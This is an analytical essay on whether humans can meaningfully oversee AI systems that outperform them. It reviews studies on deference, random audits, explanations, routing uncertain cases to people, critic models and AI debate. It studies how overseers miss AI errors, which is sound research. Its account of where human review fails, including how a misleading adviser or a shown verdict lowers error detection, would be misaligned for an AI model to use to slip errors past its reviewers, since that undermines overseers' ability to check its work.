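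Track records are the most promising of the five. Someone who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still go outside on the predicted day and see whether it happens. AI systems are better suited to this kind of check than people, since a developer can run one on thousands of questions with known answers. However, a system's accuracy on those questions may not extend to the questions people need it to answer.

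An authority can also lose that status. Jäger repeats Zagzebski's example of a doctor who has always given sensible advice but one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should then stop treating her as a medical authority. Jäger also reports Thomas Grundmann's view that laypeople can always use reasons from outside the field to decide whether someone still deserves their trust. They can ask whether other authorities disagree, whether the person has made a logical mistake, and whether the claim has false implications for another subject.

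These checks work when the doctor says 4,000 pills, but they fail when the doctor says 40 milligrams and the right dose is 4. The advice contains no contradiction, no other authority has seen it, and both doses look equally reasonable to the patient. Most errors that get past a weaker reviewer are of this kind.

### Lange's four conditions

Lange argues that the usual objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system. A human authority may overlook something that a layperson knows, but users may assume that an AI system with an impressive record has already considered everything they could add. People can also come to doubt a human authority who hesitates or contradicts themselves, while Lange thinks AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. This is truer of a program that labels scans than of a language model, which often expresses doubt and gives reasons, though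 the doubt and the reasons may be inaccurate. Finally, a doctor who gives up their own reasoning for a verdict given without reasons has no reasoning left.

Lange therefore proposes that users defer to a proven system by default, but withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
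- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Under this proposal, which Lange presents as an alternative to preemption, the user treats the system's output as one reason among others. But if none of the four conditions applies, the user defers, much as a preemptionist would. The practical difference is that users must watch for the exceptions. Lange hopes this would also keep their skills from deteriorating, and he sees it as a reason for human control that does not depend on moral arguments. The proposal therefore works only as well as users can notice the exceptions, and a user much less competent than the system will notice some more easily than others.

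A weaker reviewer can most easily notice an exception when the system never received a relevant fact. A nurse who knows that a patient stopped taking a drug last week can check whether this was in the record the program used. The nurse only needs to suspect that the fact might matter, which doesn't require being better than the program at diagnosis. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that contextual information helped radiologists where AI predictions did not. Exceptions are harder to identify when the system received the fact but seems to have given it little weight, because the system may have made a mistake or the fact may be less important than the reviewer thinks.

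A reviewer can sometimes tell from the label alone that a question falls outside the validated area, as when a clinic uses a program tested on adults to read a child's X-ray. Other mismatches are invisible to anyone who does not know the subject. In the example of the new scanners, the images might look the same even to the radiologists but differ in ways that affect the program. Mismatches are harder still to recognise with general-purpose language models, because people use them for almost everything and there may be no list of the tasks they have been validated on.

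A reviewer with no expertise in the subject can still look for a comparable authority who disagrees, if they have access to one. But the reviewer then has to decide between two parties who both know more than the reviewer does. Non-specialists were in this position when the committee accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof and Woit objected to it. Someone who can wait can sensibly defer to neither, but a doctor with a patient in front of them has to choose. If the second authority agrees with the first, it may only be because they share the same error.

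Evidence of recurring errors is the hardest to get because someone must first recognise the errors. The reviewers who most need this evidence are least able to produce it, and nobody will produce it if everyone defers. Lange accepts that his standard is demanding and thinks few current systems meet it, since they would need sustained accuracy, ongoing reliability checks and a way for users to detect the exceptions. Some narrow medical imaging programs come close, and he also mentions continuously audited systems in finance and engineering.

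### Random audits

An audit can supply the evidence that a deferring reviewer cannot. An organisation picks some of the system's outputs at random and checks them by the best means available, such as asking a panel of specialists or waiting for the outcome, while everyone else can go on deferring. If the audits show that the system's error rate has risen above the reviewers', the first premise is no longer true.

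Auditors must pick outputs at random. If they checked only the outputs they doubted, they would miss the errors that look convincing. Unlike a set of planted errors, a random sample can also include mistakes nobody thought of.

The cost of auditing depends on how reliable the system is. If auditors examine n outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is under 1% takes about 300 audits that find no errors, and under 0.1% takes about 3,000. If each audit takes specialists days, as the reviews by Kirgis and colleagues did, few organisations could afford that many.

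The greater difficulty is that audits need an answer key. Suppose the only available auditors are people who are right 80% of the time, and they answer each question without seeing the system's answer. If errors are independent, the rate at which they disagree with the system is

disagreement rate = 0.20 + 0.60 × (system's error rate).

When the system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the rate at which auditors disagree with it rises only from 23% to 26%. Detecting the doubling takes about 1,600 audits, compared with about 180 if the auditors were always right (for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, starting from a known rate). So weak auditors can notice that a stronger system is getting worse, but they need nearly nine times as many cases as perfect auditors would.

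If auditors make the same errors as the system, they may not notice when it becomes less accurate. Suppose the system's errors rise from 5 to 10 in 100, and the auditors would have made all five of the new errors too. Disagreement then falls from 23 cases to 18, and the system appears to have improved. No number of audits by the same people would correct this, so they would need a different source of evidence, such as outcomes in the world or a formal check.

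Random audits are thus a good answer to the trap when somebody can still establish the truth afterwards, even if doing so is slow and expensive. They show whether deference is still justified overall, but they don't identify which of today's outputs is wrong, so the second premise still holds. They also reveal little about rare disasters, and their results go out of date whenever the developer changes the system. Audits require people who can still judge independently, so an organisation has to let some of its staff keep working without the system's answers.

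### When people defer although they could check

People do not follow the argument consistently. They sometimes defer when neither premise holds, and sometimes override a system they would do better to trust.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. The proposed mark was always wrong, because some teachers saw work with four right answers out of five, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with one, which deserved a 2. The experimenters randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark.

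When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of about 1.4 points away from the fair mark, compared with about 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI system. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but this result is imprecise and compatible with an effect of 0.3 points in either direction.

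The teachers had no evidence that the AI was more accurate than they were, and they could see what the right answer was. So neither the argument above nor a lack of competence can explain their deference. They also didn't say they trusted AI graders. Asked on a scale from −5 to +5 whether AI can grade fairly, they averaged almost exactly zero, and their willingness to let it grade averaged −1.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as able. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have rated the graders partly to justify those marks. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with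 technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

The more important finding may be how much teachers deferred to either source. With all the information in front of them, they corrected only about half of a three-point error, even when it came from a colleague. Each teacher marked one piece of work and no proposed mark was right, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would change a correct mark. In *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers told Monash University that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

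### When the AI is the better party

The teachers deferred too easily, but in many experiments people would have done better to defer more often. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone and the two did together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

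They report differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results. A value of 0.5 counts as medium.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

When the AI was more accurate than the person, adding the person made the results worse. People lost more by overturning the AI's right answers than they gained by correcting its wrong ones, so always deferring to the AI would have been the better policy on average in these experiments.

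Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people had help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and with the AI they reached 90%, which was better than either alone. If the errors were independent, at least one party was right in about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the bird images. People could therefore have beaten the AI in both tasks by choosing well between its answer and their own, but they did so only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This would support the second premise, since the people with the most reason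 to defer would be the worst at recognising when they shouldn't.

The average result does not apply to every case. Results varied enormously between experiments, and most tasks were choices between fixed options, while tasks that involved creating something showed a small and uncertain gain. Vaccaro and colleagues note that including a person who lowers average accuracy can be worthwhile if that person prevents rare but severe errors. Part of the shortfall may also come from comparing the team with whichever party scored higher in each experiment. That party was sometimes just luckier, which makes the benchmark slightly too high.

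Later work has complicated the finding but not overturned it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the original analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned whether the answers had been right. Without that feedback, people had little chance to learn when to trust the system.

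Teams did slightly better than the better party alone in conditions with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse in conditions without it (g = −0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the gap. If feedback does help, it weakens the second premise, because people can learn to recognise some of the exceptions, though many overseers never get such feedback.

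The most direct update is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI on its own, teams again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). This figure does not separate out the experiments in which the AI was better, so the −0.54 from 2024 remains more relevant to competence asymmetry, though it comes from older, mostly non-generative systems.

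AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different family check a larger random sample. They describe their own checks as small and warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. Anyone who relies on the −0.35 figure is therefore partly deferring to an AI system on the basis of a random audit.

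## Whether explanations help people catch errors

A reviewer who doesn't want to defer blindly to an AI system can ask it to explain its answer. The explanation may give them a way to check the answer, or it may just persuade them that the answer is right. Persuasion helps only when the answer is right, so it doesn't help them catch errors.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, illustrate the difference with AI systems that explain their answers by highlighting text. When asked where Albert Einstein was born, an AI answers Ulm and highlights the words in a trusted biography that say so. Those words are enough for a reader to confirm the answer. When asked whether a film review is positive, an AI answers yes and highlights the opening sentence, where the reviewer praises the special effects. Such praise is a sensible reason to call a review positive, but this reviewer ends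 by calling the film terrible. The reader can discover this only by reading the whole review, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Explanations that make people agree

In early experiments, people who received explanations along with an AI's advice made better decisions than people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a weakness in this evidence for explanations. In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, whether or not they understood its reasons.

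Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted phrases. For the logic questions, it was a short argument prepared by a person, who took the arguments for correct answers from a textbook and wrote the arguments for wrong answers in the same tone.

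On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when also shown an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The false alarm rate and the catch rate both fell, as one would expect if explanations made people less inclined to object but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

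Explanations did help with the book reviews, improving people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people working alone found easy, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who saw such obvious mistakes may have learned to rely on the AI less. An overseer less competent than the AI would find fewer of its mistakes obvious.

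In another version, the AI highlighted evidence for both possible answers when its confidence was low. People agreed with it less often in those cases, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations that should have revealed an AI model's errors. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge from symptoms, test results and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians judged some cases alone, some with the predictions of a standard AI model and some with those of a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had based its prediction on.

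The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps offered as explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and the table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

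| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps restored only about two of the eleven points the clinicians had lost, and even this gain may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat but probably did not make up the whole loss. Sarah Jabbour commented that clinicians need to understand what an explanation means. Someone unfamiliar with heatmaps may not realise that a bright patch over a bone is a reason to reject a diagnosis of pneumonia.

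Even highly trained specialists may gain little from seeing which parts of an image influenced an AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and this kind of explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant.

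### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier explanations had failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. If so, people who accept the AI's answer without checking are making a reasonable choice about how to use their effort, and making the check easier should change their behaviour.

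They tested this in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would discover the mistake.

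The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, but not in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. People can solve a small maze about as easily as they can check a solution. When the AI gave its path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong suggestions as with no explanation. The directions contained the same information, but following them through the maze was hard work.

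Vasconcelos and colleagues also marked the error itself by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in this group accepted a wrong suggestion, though the group had only 15 people. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

These results fit Fok and Weld's thesis that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. By better decisions they mean ones more accurate than either the person or the AI would make alone. A path through a maze works like a certificate, because people can check the answer by following it. Most explanations in earlier experiments instead described how the AI had reached its answer, for example by listing the factors that had influenced a prediction about whether a defendant would reoffend. Such a list doesn't show whether the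 prediction is right. An AI can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and a reader who spots a bad reason may reject a correct answer.

On this view, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the system found its answer. People often reach a solution by intuition and work out the argument for it afterwards, and the argument is still useful if others can check it. A complete list of the numerical weights in a large model would be accurate but practically useless to someone deciding about a single case.

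If people can reliably recognise the AI's correct answers and solve the remaining cases themselves, even a poor AI is useful. With s for the AI's accuracy and r for the person's,

accuracy together = s + (1 − s) × r,

assuming that the person is right equally often on the cases the AI gets wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time. With its help, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%. In the last section's example, where the system is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%, the formula gives 99%, four points more than always deferring.

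Fok and Weld's evidence for their thesis is suggestive but not a real test. They list 29 results from earlier studies. In five of them, explanations helped people and AI together do better than either did alone. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in all five cases and in none of the other 24. But they knew the results when they made these judgements, and some are debatable. For example, they counted Bowman and colleagues' timed reading task as allowing verification, although a reader with five minutes could check only some of what the model said about the story. The list also includes the maze experiments and those by Bansal and colleagues, so these cannot independently confirm the thesis.

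Jabbour and colleagues' later results are consistent with Fok and Weld's thesis, since a heatmap does not verify a diagnosis and the heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions. Fok and Weld allow that an explanation can sometimes expose an obvious flaw in a model. Their example, a lung diagnosis based on something outside the lung, is almost the same as the one in Jabbour and colleagues' study, where the clinicians' results suggest that people may miss even a flaw of this kind.

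The maze results also show that allowing verification is not enough for an explanation to help. Both the written directions and the highlighted path through a small maze allowed verification, but neither helped. The benefit depended on how much effort the explanation saved, and Fok and Weld do treat verification as a matter of degree.

Their thesis is less encouraging for a reviewer who knows much less than the system. They cite research on group problem-solving, according to which someone with the right answer can convince the others only if the others know enough to recognise it. The mazes required no such knowledge, because anyone can see that a path runs through a wall.

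Even with mazes, some answers are hard to verify. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that identifies which of three exits is closest. They expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, because people could compare the lengths. But people would still have to trust that each path is the shortest to its exit, since a drawing of one path cannot show that no shorter one exists.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

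In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested explanations on a task much closer to real oversight, checking facts in text that an AI had written. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's chatbot, Gemini, had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the answer key.

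A second AI then checked the same sentences. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence word for word, wrote its reasoning and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs with formatting errors and took the majority verdict from the rest. The AI's confidence was the share of those remaining runs that agreed with the majority. If 30 usable runs split 18 to 12, its confidence was 60%.

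Overall, the AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Without its help, 475 crowd workers with no special training in fact-checking were individually right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time.

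Jain and colleagues therefore used people's verdicts for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain from sending cases to people is

share of cases sent × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them).

Here the share is 280 out of 1,918, or 14.6%, and the difference in accuracy is 10.8 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 1.6 points.

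The method depends on the AI being less accurate when it is less confident. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 280 sentences would be no harder than the others. The AI would be right on about 87.7% of them and the majority of people on about 80.6%, so sending them to people would lower overall accuracy by about one point. People's accuracy must also fall less than the AI's on the doubtful cases, or sending those cases to people won't help.

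Even with a good measure of confidence, sending people only the AI's less confident answers leaves many errors unreviewed. Going by the figures, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 125 of these were among the 1,638 on which it was more confident. Agreement between runs is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because an AI that makes the same mistake every time will appear completely sure of it.

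Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on new sentences. But a range of thresholds beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

Routing worked because it found cases where people still judged better than the AI, so the experiment does not show that people can oversee a system on cases where it is better than they are. When people checked all the sentences with the AI's help, they did better than people without help but worse than the AI. If a future system were more accurate than people even on the cases it found hardest, no routing threshold would produce a gain.

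### Evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about, even though people were already better at those than the AI. They put participants into ten groups. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. One of those nine saw two versions of the AI's work that argued for opposite verdicts.

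People's accuracy on the 280 sentences improved significantly only with the display that showed the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. The table compares this display with working alone and with a display that added the reasoning and verdict. The figures are for individuals, and the 45% is an estimate based on the others.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
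|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

When shown the AI's reasoning and verdict, people caught far fewer of its errors than they would have caught alone. They also wrongly disagreed with it less often when it was right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. They caught about as few errors when they also saw the AI's confidence, even though that confidence was low and they had read warnings that the information could be misleading. Showing only the verdict did not significantly reduce people's accuracy on the AI's errors, but showing the verdict and the confidence did.

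On the measures from the first section, people working alone had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.85 and an objection threshold (c) of about 0.1. Those who saw only the evidence had a sensitivity of about 1.2 and a threshold of about 0.2, and those who also saw the reasoning and verdict had a sensitivity of about 0.95 and a threshold of about 0.6. These values are rough because they pool many people and sentences, but they suggest that the evidence mainly helped people tell right from wrong, while the reasoning and verdict mainly made them readier to agree.

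This both supports and complicates Fok and Weld's thesis. The people who saw the verdict had the same kind of evidence as those who did not, so they could have checked the AI's work just as well. Seeing a finished answer may have given them a reason to stop looking. An explanation that lets people check the AI's work is therefore not enough if it also makes checking seem unnecessary.

Jain and colleagues repeated some of the conditions with a bonus for people who got at least 80% of their ratings right, but this did not solve the problem. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, people working alone were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it. People who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than people working alone. In the mazes, a bonus could motivate people to take the care needed to notice a wall, but recognising that a web page does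 not quite support a claim may take more than care.

### What changed with practice

To measure the full benefit of showing evidence, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with this display and again took the majority verdict. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and using its verdicts for these sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. But participants from the earlier experiments could join this one, so some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice.

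A final round of experiments suggests that much of it did. Individuals without help were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Overall accuracy was nearly the same whether the doubtful cases went to people without help (90.3%) or to people who saw the evidence (90.5%). Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

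Jain and colleagues conclude that the right form of help is a "moving target" that depends on how skilled the raters are. Practised raters may have become so good at finding evidence that the AI's selection saved them little effort, much as the highlighted path saved little effort in the small mazes. However, the researchers did not assign practice at random. The raters had also gained experience from other teams' fact-checking tasks, and the weaker ones may have been less likely to return.

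The harm from showing the verdict is better established than the benefit of showing only the evidence. Taken alone, that benefit had about a 2% chance of arising by luck, but with nine displays in the comparison, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck could be as high as 20%. The benefit was also not statistically significant among people who could earn a bonus, or in the final round. By contrast, people who saw the reasoning and verdict did much worse on the AI's errors with and without a bonus, and the fullest display was still harmful in the final round.

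*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gives some independent support for showing evidence. In its experiment, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including the wrong ones, while links to sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but this helps only when there is a contradiction and the reviewer notices it.

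### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. A user who can read these steps might be able to find the one that is wrong, as a teacher does when a pupil shows their working.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested this by showing people chains of reasoning that contained planted errors. Agreement with the model's answer best predicted whether they trusted the model, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed and trusted more also found fewer of the errors. Someone who starts from the conclusion may catch bad reasoning behind an answer they already doubt, but a less competent reviewer often has no reason to doubt the wrong answer.

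Missing steps were the hardest errors to detect. People tended to assume that the model had left out a step because it was too obvious to mention, and did not ask whether the unstated assumption was true. A reviewer who checks an argument one step at a time can therefore judge every written step correctly and still miss the one that was left out. Noticing a gap requires some idea of what the complete argument should look like, and a weaker reviewer lacks that knowledge.

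Long chains of reasoning are also hard to follow. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found them repetitive and badly organised, and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction partway through. To find errors, some participants began with the model's plan, some went to the main assumptions or results, and others watched for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Participants asked for shorter versions that highlight the assumptions and turning points. These would be quicker to read, but if the same model writes them, the reviewer has to rely on the model to include the assumption that is wrong.

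## Whether critiques, debate and divided tasks help people catch errors

When an AI system explains its own answer, it usually gives the reviewer only reasons to accept it. Researchers have therefore tried having another AI model point out flaws or argue for a different answer. They have also tried showing reviewers several possible answers, or dividing a task into parts that a person can judge. All of these methods give the reviewer more AI-written material, and the reviewer still has to decide what to believe.

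### Critics that point out flaws

A critic model reads a question and an answer and writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. The reviewer then has to judge whether each comment is right, which should be easier than finding the flaw unaided.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested at OpenAI whether critiques help people find flaws in short summaries of long texts. Reviewers had to list every flaw they could find in a summary, and some saw up to eight comments from a critic. Writers had deliberately planted a hard-to-detect flaw in some summaries. Reviewers found these flaws 27% of the time without the critic's comments and 45% of the time with them.

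The reviewers' criticisms were valid about as often without the critic (73%) as with it (71%). But reviewers made more criticisms with the critic, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.2 to about 0.4. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reviewers being more willing to object.

Saunders and colleagues also found that models could often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and this gap showed no clear sign of closing in larger models. This is another reason not to assume an answer is correct because a critic reports no flaws.

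Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then rated several critiques of the code. They knew what the bug was, so they could easily see whether a critique mentioned it. OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

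CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. However, a person had already noticed every bug in this set, so the result provides little evidence about errors that people miss.

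CriticGPT checked answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", and people reviewed the ones in which it reported a problem. They agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% comes only from answers in which it had already reported a problem.

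McAleese and colleagues also tested people and CriticGPT together by giving contractors CriticGPT's comments to delete, edit or add to. The contractors kept or deleted comments more often than they added their own. The resulting critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, though more than those people wrote alone. So the contractors mainly helped by removing the critic's mistakes, which a reviewer who cannot tell a real bug from an invented one would do poorly.

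Making the critic's list longer does not solve this, because critics that make more claims catch more real bugs but also invent more. In signal detection terms, a longer list lowers the threshold for objecting without necessarily raising sensitivity, which is the ability to tell real bugs from invented ones.

In the experiment that came closest to competence asymmetry, critiques from a GPT-4-sized model did not significantly help contractors choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem. One solution passed its tests and the other failed, and the contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because they sampled many solutions to find a correct one but gave the critic only one attempt at critiquing each. Today's critics are much stronger, but so are the systems whose work they would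 review, and a critique still helps only if the critic can find the error and the reviewer can confirm it.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A single critic can mislead the reviewer with a false objection. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, lets another AI answer the objection. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question for a fixed number of rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The hope is that models trained to win will learn to tell the truth, because it should be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

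Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the experimenters assign to it. The assigned answer is correct half the time, and the judge can ask the adviser questions.

Early results on debate conflicted, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on hard questions about long texts. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and helped them more when the debaters were trained or selected to be persuasive.

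In the two later experiments, only the debaters could read the story. Without their help, the judge could do little more than guess the answers to questions about it, so a debate could help a lot. The debaters could quote the story, and if one quoted a line out of context, the other could quote the next line. The judge could easily understand these quotations and had only lacked access to them.

These experiments therefore show that debate can bring out missing facts, but not that it helps a judge who has all the facts and cannot follow them. Like Bowman and colleagues' timed reading task, they create an information gap that would close if the judge read the story. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer the question alone.

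### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

In two newer experiments, people gave their answers before and after a debate. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges could question the debaters, which were both GPT-4o and could cite reference sources.

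Carro and colleagues used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no hidden text. Their questions were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main debate condition, each person judged one debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. The table shows how many judges chose the correct answer from two options.

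| Experiment | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. The COVID-19 results help explain why. Judges were easier to move towards the truth than away from it. A right adviser changed the minds of 74.7% of judges who had started with the wrong answer, but a wrong adviser still led 50.7% of those who had started with the right answer to abandon it.

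This comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because few people would consult a system that is wrong half of the time. According to the detailed results, judges chose the right answer about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and about 37% of the time when it was wrong. If they responded to its arguments in the same way, an adviser that was right 70% of the time would have led them to the right answer about 70% of the time, the same as debate. Debate would therefore have no advantage over an adviser at least that accurate, although it might still help if the adviser had a reason to lie.

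The advantage of debate also varied between groups. Judges with mainstream views ended up 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. For sceptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

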